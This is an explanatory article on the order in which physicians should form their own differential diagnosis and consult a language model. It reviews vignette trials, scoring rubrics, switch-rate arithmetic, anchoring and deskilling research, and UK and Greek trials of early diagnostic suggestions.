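# Should physicians write their own differential diagnosis before consulting a language model?

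## Differential diagnosis, language-model assistants and the order of consultation

A differential diagnosis, or differential for short, is the ranked list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings. Physicians use one because most symptoms have several possible causes. For a patient with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath, the list might include a heart attack, a blood clot in the lungs, pneumonia and a panic attack. Each condition points to a different next step, such as an electrocardiogram for the heart attack or a scan of the lung arteries for the clot. As results come in, the physician removes some conditions, moves others up and sometimes adds one. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023) describes an iterative process that draws on the patient's history, the physical examination and investigations.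 Physicians rank conditions mostly by likelihood, but they often keep an improbable one on the list because missing it could kill the patient.

Language models are AI systems that are trained on text and answer in prose. They can produce a list of possible diagnoses in seconds, but some of their suggestions are wrong, and the physician has to work out which. Researchers disagree about whether physicians do this better after writing their own list, and about the downsides of that extra step when the model is right.

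### How physicians consult a model

Physicians use both general chatbots and products made for medicine. The Miami Herald reported in 2026 that users of OpenEvidence, a service with models trained on medical journals and similar research, can enter a patient's characteristics and symptoms and ask for possible explanations. Its competitors include UpToDate, a long-established reference work that now has a chatbot, and OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians.

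Physicians vary a good deal in what they type into a chatbot. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) drew on interviews with 22 US physicians who had worked through mock cases with GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, and on the chat logs of two trials. They sorted the physicians' inputs by how much of the case they included. "Copy-pasters" gave the chatbot the entire case, "selective copy-pasters" gave it chosen passages, "summarizers" rewrote the case in their own words, and "searchers" typed a short, search-engine-style query. Copy-pasting and searching were the most common. The logs in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, which used a chest-pain case, contain a similar range, from questions about heart-association guidelines to whole cases pasted in.

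Siden and colleagues expected fuller inputs to go with better answers, but found that no style scored higher than the others. The reasons physicians gave in interviews are more useful. One copy-paster wanted a broad list of possibilities to start their thinking. A searcher already had a diagnosis and wanted to check it, and "not have a computer give me a diagnosis initially". Without being told to, the first consulted the chatbot before forming a diagnosis and the second did so afterward.

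The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) put the share of US physicians who use AI for "assistive diagnosis" at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. The association ran the survey in January and early February, and 1,342 physicians answered that question. The category covers any AI that helps with diagnosis, so chatbots account for an unknown part of the 17%. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports from usage records that 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners submitted 270 million queries to OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these, 13.9%, or about 37 million, concerned diagnosis. Neither source shows whether clinicians had settled on a diagnosis before consulting the AI.

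### The two orders

In the clinician-first order, also called "human-first" or "AI as second opinion", the clinician records a diagnosis or a differential before seeing the AI's. In the AI-first order, or "AI as first opinion", the clinician sees the AI's suggestions before recording any answer. The two orders are defined by when the clinician records an answer, not when they first think of one. A physician who reads a case before pasting it into a chatbot will usually have a hunch by the time the reply appears, but a hunch is easier to revise without noticing than a written list.

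Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), customised GPT-4 for use either before or after physicians gave their own answers. Physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and read the model's five ranked diagnoses and seven proposed next steps before answering. Those in the clinician-first group began without the model, using ordinary references such as UpToDate, PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its analysis, and had to choose whether to revise or keep each answer. Both groups could also see a synthesis of where physician and model agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

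Early support is a variant of AI-first for live practice, in which the clinician sees a list of diagnoses to consider at the start of a consultation, before gathering information. The physician still has time to ask the patient different questions in light of the suggestions. Trials on written cases lack this advantage because someone else has already asked the questions.

The terms "automation bias" and "anchoring" recur in the arguments over which order is better. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it enough. Anchoring is the tendency for the first answer seen or given to influence later judgement, and it can affect the clinician or the model.

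### How a vignette trial works

Most of the evidence on order comes from vignettes, which are written patient cases. Researchers know the correct diagnosis, give every participant the same cases, and randomly assign the kind of help each one gets. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for the Stanford-led work. Its cases came from a bank of 105, all based on real patients, that an earlier evaluation of diagnostic software had used. The cases had never been released publicly, so GPT-4 could not have been trained on them. Four physicians on the team chose six, excluding those with an obvious answer and those about exceedingly rare diseases. They also replaced phrases that would give a disease away, such as "livedo reticularis", a skin sign that would tip off a specialist, which they changed to "purple, red, lacy rash".

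Fifty physicians had an hour to work through as many of six cases as they could, in random order, with instructions to put quality ahead of finishing. Half had GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and answer form but randomised the order of consultation instead of access to GPT-4.

A trial like this also needs a measure of how well the physicians and the model each perform alone. Everett and colleagues measured the physicians' unaided performance using the answers that the clinician-first group wrote before seeing the model's output. For the model's accuracy alone, they randomly selected five of its initial outputs per case from the AI-first group, where those outputs were based on the case alone. The model had offered more answers than the form allowed, so the graders counted its top three diagnoses and the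 first three of its seven next steps. The choice of next steps is a little arbitrary, because nobody had asked the model to rank them.

The format's weakness is that it presents a complete case. Everett and colleagues point out that practising clinicians have to take the history, examine the patient and choose the tests, and that the vignettes take this work as done and don't measure it. They add that language models have often trained on similar structured cases, which may favour the model.

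### How graders score the answers

The simplest measure of a differential diagnosis is whether it includes the correct diagnosis. Top-n accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first n listed. A model or physician can score much higher on top-5 accuracy than on top-1 accuracy, which counts only the first diagnosis.

To grade the reasoning too, Goh and colleagues adapted an exercise called structured reflection, in which physicians write down the findings for and against each diagnosis they are considering. Participants did this for three candidate diagnoses, committed to a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps, such as tests. The maximum score was 19 points.

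| Part of the answer | Points available |
|---|---|
| Three plausible diagnoses | 1 each, 3 in all |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | 2 each, 6 in all |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | 2 each, 6 in all |
| Final diagnosis | 2 |
| Next steps | 2 |

For the final diagnosis, graders gave two points for the best answer and one for an answer that was plausible, or correct but too vague. Two physicians graded each case without knowing which group it came from, and they also graded the model's own answers, unlabelled, among the others. When their scores differed by more than 10% of the final score, they met and tried to agree. The weighted kappa was 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is respectable for this kind of judgement, but graders could still disagree about individual cases.

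Everett and colleagues use "diagnostic accuracy" to mean the total score on this 19-point rubric, which gives 12 points for findings and only two for the final diagnosis. A physician who lists three plausible diagnoses, argues them all perfectly and proposes the right tests, but then picks the wrong one of the three, still earns 18 points, or 95%. A physician who names the right disease and the right tests, along with two other plausible diagnoses, but leaves the findings blank gets 7 points, or 37%. An implausible diagnosis loses only its own point, because the graders did not penalise sound reasoning about it. A score of 75% therefore does not imply that physicians found the right disease in three cases out of four. For that reason, Everett and colleagues also report the final diagnosis and next steps separately, as a "clinically actionable" score from 0 to 4.

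A language model can do well or badly on the same cases depending on whether graders score its final diagnosis or its differential. Medical Economics reported on a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, took 21 language models step by step through 29 vignettes. The models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when given complete information, but they failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time.

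### Harmful and helpful switches

If each answer is counted as right or wrong instead of scored with the rubric, every case falls into one of four cells before the physician and the model influence each other: both are right, only the physician is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | They agree on the correct diagnosis | Only the clinician is right: a harmful switch is possible |
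| **Clinician wrong** | Only the AI is right: a helpful switch is possible | Neither has the correct diagnosis |

A harmful switch is giving up a correct diagnosis after seeing a wrong suggestion. A helpful switch is replacing a wrong diagnosis after seeing a correct suggestion. The harmful switch rate is the share of cases in the "only the clinician is right" cell in which the clinician gives way, and the helpful switch rate is the corresponding share in the "only the AI is right" cell. The clinician's accuracy after seeing the AI follows directly:

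**final accuracy = unaided accuracy − (harmful switch rate × share of cases where only the clinician is right) + (helpful switch rate × share of cases where only the AI is right)**

The formula leaves out some rarer events. A clinician might abandon a correct diagnosis even though the model gave the same one, or might reach the correct diagnosis in discussion with the model when both initial diagnoses were wrong. The approximation is good enough for comparing the two orders.

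Switch rates are easier to measure under clinician-first, because researchers have the clinician's earlier answer and can count the switches. Under AI-first there is no earlier answer, so they have to estimate what the clinician would have said, usually from similar clinicians who worked on the same cases without AI. If 60% of unaided physicians solve a case, but only 30% of those who began with a wrong suggestion do, the suggestion has halved the share of correct answers. Researchers can then estimate a harmful switch rate of about 50% without having observed any individual switches.

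### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. Clinicians are right in 75% of cases unaided. Their errors are independent of the model's, so the model is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the clinician is. When clinicians consult the model first, they make 50% of the possible harmful switches and 80% of the possible helpful ones. Writing their own answer first makes them less willing to switch, and the rates drop to 20% and 50%.

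If a model is right in 90% of cases and a clinician in 75%, and their errors are independent, the clinician alone is right in 7.5% of cases (0.75 × 0.10) and the model alone in 22.5% (0.25 × 0.90).

- AI-first: 75 − (0.5 × 7.5) + (0.8 × 22.5) = 89.25%
- Clinician-first: 75 − (0.2 × 7.5) + (0.5 × 22.5) = 84.75%

Consulting the model first does better here by 4.5 percentage points. The model seldom leads physicians away from a correct diagnosis, so sticking to their own answer prevents few errors and causes them to miss many corrections.

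With a model that is right in only 60% of cases, the two shares become 30% and 15%.

- AI-first: 75 − (0.5 × 30) + (0.8 × 15) = 72%
- Clinician-first: 75 − (0.2 × 30) + (0.5 × 15) = 76.5%

Physicians who write their own differential first now do better than those who consult the AI first, by the same margin, and the AI-first physicians do worse than if they had never consulted it.

In this example, the two orders tie when the model is exactly as accurate as the clinician. Going clinician-first lowers both switch rates by 30 percentage points, so it saves 30% of the cases where only the clinician is right and loses 30% of the cases where only the model is right. These effects cancel when the two groups of cases are the same size, which happens whenever the clinician and model are equally accurate, because the cases both get right add the same amount to each one's total. If each is 75% accurate,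 both orders yield 80.6% accuracy.

That argument doesn't depend on the clinician's and the model's errors being independent, and they probably aren't, since cases that are hard for one are likely to be hard for the other. If the 90% model were right on every case the clinician gets right, the totals would fall to 87% for AI-first and 82.5% for clinician-first, still 4.5 points apart.

The result depends entirely on the two rates dropping equally, which is not guaranteed. Suppose committing first cut harmful switches from 50% to 20%, as before, but cut helpful ones only from 80% to 70%. With independent errors, clinician-first would then do better than AI-first for any model less than 90% accurate, including many that are more accurate than the clinician. If committing first instead cut harmful switches by 10 percentage points and helpful ones by 30, AI-first would do better whenever the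 model was more than 50% accurate.

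## The case for writing a differential before seeing the model's

Physicians who favour writing their own differential first are usually happy to use a model afterwards. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department about a dermatology trial, says physicians' "ability to catch AI errors depends on thinking for themselves first". *The 5R's of large language model‐assisted diagnosis*, a framework for hospital physicians, says they "must start with their own diagnostic thinking (to avoid deskilling)". A German trainee in general practice, interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, used a model to look for conditions they hadn't thought of, and added, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

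Four arguments, about anchoring, effort, independence and skill, support writing the differential first. They rest on different premises, so a physician can reject one and still accept another.

### Anchoring

In the best-known anchoring experiment, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw the 10 and 45 among people who saw the 65. Unlike the wheel's number, a model's diagnosis deserves some weight, but physicians who see it early may give it too much without noticing.

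An early suggestion can also change which facts the physician collects. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* gives a hypothetical case in which a junior emergency doctor sees a patient with unusual chest pain and slight changes on the electrocardiogram. The doctor types the symptoms into a chatbot, which returns a broad list with muscle pain and anxiety at the top. Each diagnosis on the list is plausible, and a heart attack may be among them, but the ranking makes the blood test for heart damage seem less urgent. The doctor delays the test and diagnoses the heart attack late.

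A model's suggestion can also change how a physician interprets existing findings. In *Issue Brief #27*, written for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), Biro and Salvador warn of "functional fixedness", in which clinicians may be less likely to consider unusual alternatives once a model has suggested a plausible diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an eye-tracking study that provides some evidence that AI affects what clinicians look for. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Among the cancers that the AI missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The readers' gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually large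 number of AI errors. Because it only compared readings with and without prompts, it can't show whether an independent first reading would have protected the readers.

The anchoring argument has a gap, because a physician's own first idea is also an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and gave others the same numbers in ascending order. The median guess was 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order. The true answer is 40,320. People multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from their own partial result. A physician who writes "pneumonia" at the top of a list may also adjust too little from that first idea. Biro and Salvador also point out that clinicians may examine an AI's output less carefully when it agrees with what they already suspect, which can only happen if they suspect something first.

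The argument must therefore assume that anchoring on one's own differential does less harm than anchoring on the model's. This is plausible when the physician is often right and the model is often wrong, because the physician will then usually be anchored to a correct answer. The assumption is much harder to defend when the physician is less accurate than the model.

### Effort

It is easier to read a list of diagnoses and find it reasonable than to produce one. Researchers who study diagnostic error use the term "cognitive forcing function" for anything that interrupts a quick judgement as it is being made and makes the person think it through. Examples include a checklist, a diagnostic "time-out", or a requirement to rule out an alternative explicitly. Requiring physicians to write a differential before they see the model's is another example.

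Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on 199 people recruited online. For each photograph of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, choosing from about ten options at each step. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed that ingredient and recommended replacing another one.

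In one condition, participants worked without AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. Each person did two blocks of questions under different conditions. The results below pool the two immediate designs into one group and the three forcing designs into another.

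| Measure | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion immediately. They still did much worse than people with no AI, so thinking first removed only part of the harm. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a gain of 19 percentage points on those questions should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points. It rose by only one point, which implies that the forcing designs lowered accuracy by about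 5 points on the questions where the AI was right.

Buçinca and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, but the average ratings are less clear-cut. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex than the immediate ones, but the small difference in how much they wanted to use them was not statistically significant, and they liked working without AI least. Correlations give stronger evidence of a trade-off. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked a system more tended to perform worse with it. People who enjoy demanding thinking gained most from the forcing designs, and they were also the ones who significantly preferred the immediate designs. A hospital that asked physicians to write their own differential first might therefore meet resistance from those it helps most.

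This experiment is encouraging but indirect evidence for physicians. The participants were laypeople choosing ingredients for about 15 minutes, and no patients were at risk. The three forcing designs also did not differ significantly. The experiment therefore supports making people think before they see advice, but it does not show that a written answer works better than a 30-second delay.

The effort argument also depends on physicians already knowing enough to find the error by thinking harder. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do, and that interventions aimed only at bias have had inconsistent results. A physician who has never heard of a disease won't list it, however long they spend on the differential, and needs the model's list more than extra time to think.

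### Independence

According to the independence argument, physicians should write their differential before seeing the model's so that each can serve as a check on the other. A second bridge inspection similarly adds little if the inspector has copied the first report. The argument holds even if the clinician is no more accurate than the model, provided that they make some different mistakes and their answers remain separate long enough to reveal a disagreement.

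Suppose that a clinician and a model are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 4% (0.20 × 0.20). If they tend to err on the same cases, the figure is higher. For two diagnosticians with the same error rate *e*, and a correlation *r* between their errors, it is:

**both wrong = e² + r × e × (1 − e)**

| Correlation between errors | Both wrong | Share of the model's errors on which the clinician is right |
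|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

Some correlation between the clinician's errors and the model's is unavoidable because some cases are hard for everyone, but consulting the model first can add more. Suppose each alone is wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are unrelated. Both are then wrong in 4% of cases, and in another 16% (0.20 × 0.80) the model is wrong and the clinician is right. Now suppose the clinician sees the model's answer first and, when it is wrong, gives up half of the correct diagnoses they would otherwise have made. The share of cases in which both are wrong rises from 4% to 12%. The clinician may still be more accurate overall because of the model's correct answers, but is less likely to catch its mistakes.

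Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, measured how much physicians' and language models' errors overlap when neither sees the other's answer. They used 2,133 cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where medical professionals practise on vignettes, with 40,762 differentials from physicians. They gave the same cases to five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most probable diagnoses.

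To combine the lists, the researchers first matched different names for the same condition. They then gave each diagnosis one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, weighted the points by how accurate the list's source had been on other cases, and added them up. Suppose a physician lists a lung clot and then pneumonia, while the model lists pneumonia, a heart attack and then a lung clot. With equal weights, pneumonia ranks first in the combined list with 1.5 points, followed by the lung clot with 1.33 and the heart attack with 0.5.

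Combining one physician's list with one model's did better than either alone, even though four of the five models outperformed the average physician. All five models together outscored 85% of physicians, and adding physicians' lists to theirs still improved accuracy. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, had already found a similar benefit on the same platform from pooling physicians' lists, in groups as small as two.

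This was because physicians and models often missed different cases. When a model failed to list the correct diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. Their misses still overlapped more than they would by chance. Physicians missed the correct diagnosis in 49% of cases and the best model missed it in 34%, so if their errors were unrelated, both would have missed it in about 17%. The actual figure works out at about 24%, a correlation of roughly 0.3. Physicians could therefore catch some of the models' errors, but fewer than if the errors were independent.

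Zöller and colleagues caution that the gains they measured are probably an upper bound for ordinary practice, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over common, straightforward ones. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and a better model would leave fewer errors for a physician to catch. More importantly for the question of order, a formula combined the lists, so no physician had to read a model's differential and decide whether to give up their own.

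When a physician and a model answer independently, their disagreements are visible, but someone still has to settle them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studied a procedure in which a human and an AI judge a case separately and, if they disagree, a second human who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time. The researchers simulated it by recombining more than 41,000 existing human decisions from ten datasets, four of them medical. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, with a pooled advantage of 4.45 percentage points.

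This is weaker support for keeping judgements separate than it looks, because the gain came from accepting the AI's correct answers more often, not from rejecting its errors. When the AI was right and disagreed with the first human, tiebreakers agreed with it 71% of the time, while people who received its advice themselves accepted it only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. The gain outweighed this loss because the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

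A physician working alone who writes a differential and then reads the model's has to settle any disagreement between them, having already taken a side. The independence argument therefore also assumes that physicians can settle these disagreements well, or will call a colleague when they can't. It also requires physicians to keep their list from the model until it has given its own. In the clinician-first version of the customised GPT-4 system that Everett and colleagues tested, physicians entered their answers along with the case, so the model received them before giving its own. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both preliminary judgements before either side sees the other's, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

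Some evidence also suggests that AI help can make people's errors less alike. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help during the task shared fewer errors with one another than people who had none (25.7 versus 47.1 on the researchers' measure of common errors). The measure covers only overlap between people, so participants could still have shared more errors with the AI. But the result weakens the broader worry that AI advice will lead every clinician to the same wrong diagnosis.

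### Skill

A physician needs diagnostic skill to notice when a model's diagnosis is wrong. Physicians who stop forming their own diagnoses may lose that skill, a process known as deskilling. Unlike the other arguments for writing a differential first, this one is about the benefit to future patients. A physician could accept that consulting the model first would produce a better answer today and still write their own differential first as practice.

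The best evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems mark possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Sánchez describes a study in which Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it with others done without AI in the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the mix of patients or a seasonal effect could account for some or all of the drop.

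Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such decline. They followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
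|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better while the AI was on. Once it was off again, neither group performed significantly better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. This study has the stronger design because it was prospective and compared each endoscopist with themselves, but it was too small to rule out a modest decline. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes odds of finding a polyp 24% lower than before. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the result for their group is less certain than the total number of procedures suggests.

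These studies make deskilling a reasonable concern, but they don't establish that it happens. Spotting a polyp on a screen is a visual skill, very different from working out what could explain a patient's fatigue and weight loss, so colonoscopy findings for or against deskilling may not apply to differential diagnosis.

Trainees might be more vulnerable because they could fail to ever acquire the skill. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that students who treat a model as an answer engine may get less practice at generating and prioritising diagnoses. But AI can also help people learn. In *Tool and Trainer?*, participants who had AI help only during training later found 74.7% of cancers unaided, compared with 70.6% among those who had it only during the task.

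Even if deskilling is common, the argument needs evidence that writing a differential first prevents it. Neither colonoscopy study tested this, because the AI's marks appeared while the endoscopist was looking. Berger and colleagues cite education research in which people benefited from attempting a problem before using AI, which is at least the right comparison. Biro and Salvador mention the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they read it. Both suggest that a serious attempt at a differential would help preserve the skill, though a hurried list typed to get past a required screen probably would not.

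### Who recommends this order

Support for writing the differential first comes mainly from individual researchers and physicians. Sánchez describes "calibrated reliance", in which a clinician forms hypotheses before consulting the AI, treats its output as one piece of evidence and investigates any disagreement. This is a conceptual framework, and Sánchez notes that no one has shown that it improves patient outcomes. In practice, the German trainees typically developed their own ideas before using a model to check them.

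Biro and Salvador's patient-safety brief for AHRQ does not go as far. They discuss automation bias and deskilling and recommend that clinicians have "a calibrated level of trust" and ask about a tool's accuracy and limitations, but they do not tell them to diagnose first. According to its disclaimer, the brief does not necessarily represent the agency's views.

ECRI, a US non-profit that studies healthcare safety, ranked the "AI diagnostic dilemma" as its top patient-safety concern for 2026. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) lists ECRI's 14 recommendations, which include telling clinicians to use their own judgement and to seek second opinions on AI-generated diagnoses. None specifies whether clinicians should write their own differential before or after seeing the model's.

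The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) defines automation bias as putting an AI's output ahead of the clinician's "own independent judgement", and advises clinicians to investigate further when the AI contradicts their intuition. Both points assume that the clinician has formed a view, but the guide doesn't advise forming one before seeing the output. The Commission's *AI Safety Scenario* (2025) on medical images does address the order, and warns that using AI as either the "initial or secondary viewer" carries risks.

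## The case for early suggestions: trials in general practice

A physician who writes a differential before reading a model's must still be willing to change their own. Olga Kostopoulou, Brendan Delaney and colleagues, who study diagnosis in general practice, think that help at this stage often comes too late. Physicians form one or a few hypotheses within seconds of hearing the patient's complaint, which shape what they ask and how they interpret the answers. By the time they have a diagnosis to write down, they may have skipped a question that would have suggested a different one, or explained away a finding that didn't fit. On this view, suggestions should arrive before the physician starts testing a first hypothesis.

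The group also doubts that physicians know when they need help. In an earlier trial of Isabel, a program that suggests diagnoses, junior doctors in paediatric clinics sought and read its advice only about 2% of the time. A list that appears automatically at the start of a consultation reaches confident doctors as well as unsure ones.

Supporters of the clinician-first order worry that physicians will stick to the model's first ideas, while Kostopoulou and Delaney's group worry that physicians will stick to their own.

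### First impressions and missed cancers

In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers* (2017), Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues measured how much first ideas matter by having 90 UK family physicians diagnose simulated patients online. Each physician read a few lines about the patient, then asked questions by phone of a researcher, who displayed the answers on the screen. Three of the six patients had symptoms that could indicate bowel cancer, lung cancer or myeloma, a blood cancer. None of these three had an alarm symptom such as coughing up blood, and each had an existing condition that could explain the complaint. The patient with constipation, for instance, already had irritable bowel syndrome.

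The physicians thought aloud during two of the three cancer cases, so the researchers could hear whether they mentioned cancer before asking any questions. Physicians diagnosed cancer in 62% of consultations (67 of 108) when they had mentioned it at that point, and in 25% (26 of 104) when they had not. A diagnosis counted if cancer appeared anywhere in the physician's answer, even low in the differential, so many of the physicians who hadn't mentioned cancer at the start left it out of their answer entirely.

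Physicians who mentioned cancer early also asked more questions that could reveal it, but the extra questions accounted for only 29% of the association. The researchers suspect that how physicians interpret findings explains much of the rest. A physician with cancer in mind may treat mild anaemia as a clue that another would dismiss.

Patients the physician had not referred came back weeks later, no better and with new symptoms such as fatigue. Appropriate referrals rose from 33% of first consultations to 57% of second ones, but cancer diagnoses rose only from 49% to 53%. Some physicians apparently responded to the lack of improvement without reconsidering its cause. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the second consultations left out patients referred at the first, whose physicians had often already suspected cancer. Still, the problem is familiar in primary care, and a qualitative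 study of missed cancers by Robles, Abel and colleagues (2026) is titled *One of the hardest things in medicine is challenging an initial diagnosis*.

The link between first impressions and later diagnoses is an association, since physicians were not randomly assigned to think of cancer. Those who mentioned it early may have been more knowledgeable or more cautious, which would also help them diagnose it later. The size of the link is also uncertain, because in another 85 instances physicians said too little for the researchers to tell what they had in mind. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.9 times higher after an early mention if these instances are left out, and 2.4 times higher if they are all counted as "cancer not mentioned".

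Even if early thoughts steer the diagnosis, they don't have to come from a computer. A physician who writes a broad differential before asking any questions has also considered cancer early. But Kostopoulou and colleagues prefer an external list because people who are busy or overloaded with information are less likely to question their first impressions.

### The UK trial

The group's UK trial, published in 2015, tested such a list. The researchers randomised 297 general practitioners (GPs, or family physicians), including 30 trainees, into three groups of 99. Each GP saw nine simulated patients, three each with chest pain, abdominal pain and breathlessness. Each case had one correct diagnosis, but a more common condition could explain some of the symptoms. In one case, a blood clot in the lung could be mistaken for a chest infection, and in another, ovarian cancer could be mistaken for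 irritable bowel syndrome.

All the GPs began by reading the patient's age, sex, risk factors, medical history and reason for the visit. What happened next depended on the group:

- **Control:** GPs asked for whatever further information they wanted, then gave a diagnosis and chose what to do.
- **Early support:** before asking anything, GPs saw a list of possible diagnoses for at least 20 seconds and confirmed that they had read it. They could bring it back at any time.
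- **Late support:** GPs gathered information and entered a diagnosis and a plan. They then saw a list of diagnoses that their questions had not ruled out, and could ask more questions or change their answers.

| Group | Correct diagnoses (95% confidence interval) | Odds ratio against control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 63% (60 to 67) | n/a |
| Early support | 69% (66 to 73) | 1.31 (1.03 to 1.66) |
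| Late support | 65% (62 to 70) | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

Early support improved accuracy by 6 percentage points, or about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9 to one in 146. The researchers detected no difference in benefit between easy and hard cases, or between experienced and inexperienced GPs. GPs given late support were not significantly more accurate than the control group.

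This is limited evidence about timing, because the researchers compared each kind of support with control and did not report a test of early against late support. The two reported odds ratios imply an odds ratio of about 1.19 for early against late support. With 99 GPs in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, since even the larger effect, that of early support against control, only just reached significance. The two groups also saw different lists, because the late list left out diagnoses that a GP's own questions had excluded.

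The trial gives little direct support for the proposed mechanism either. If an early list prompts GPs to ask different questions, those who saw it might have searched for longer, but they asked about as many questions as the other GPs and took about as much time. They could still have asked better questions, which counting them would not show.

### Greece, and consultations with actors

Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues (2015), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians*, repeated the trial with 150 family physicians in Greece, using translations of the same materials. Physicians who received early suggestions were again more accurate than the control group, with an odds ratio of 1.67 (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31). The pooled odds ratio for the two countries was 1.40 (1.13 to 1.67), which would raise a physician's accuracy from 63% to about 70%.

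In both countries, physicians in the late group rarely changed their diagnosis after seeing the list, even though it could have corrected many wrong answers. This is the most worrying result in the two trials for anyone who wants physicians to commit to a diagnosis before consulting a model. In the terms of the earlier worked example, the helpful switch rate was low, and a low harmful switch rate did not make up for this when the suggestions included the right answer.

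The group then built early support into the software that GPs use for patient records and tested it in consultations with actors. Thirty-four London GPs each saw six actors while using their ordinary record system and, on a later day, six others while using the new tool. When a GP entered the reason for the visit, the tool displayed 16 to 22 possible diagnoses, sorted into common, uncommon and rare. As the GP recorded symptoms, the diagnoses that matched more of them moved up within their category.

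The GPs' main diagnosis was correct in 49.5% of consultations without the tool and 58% with it. Their differential included the correct diagnosis in 59% of consultations without the tool and 68% with it. With the tool, consultations did not take significantly longer, GPs did not order significantly more tests, and the actors were about as satisfied. These results address several practical objections to showing physicians a list during a visit, at least in simulated consultations with no interruptions.

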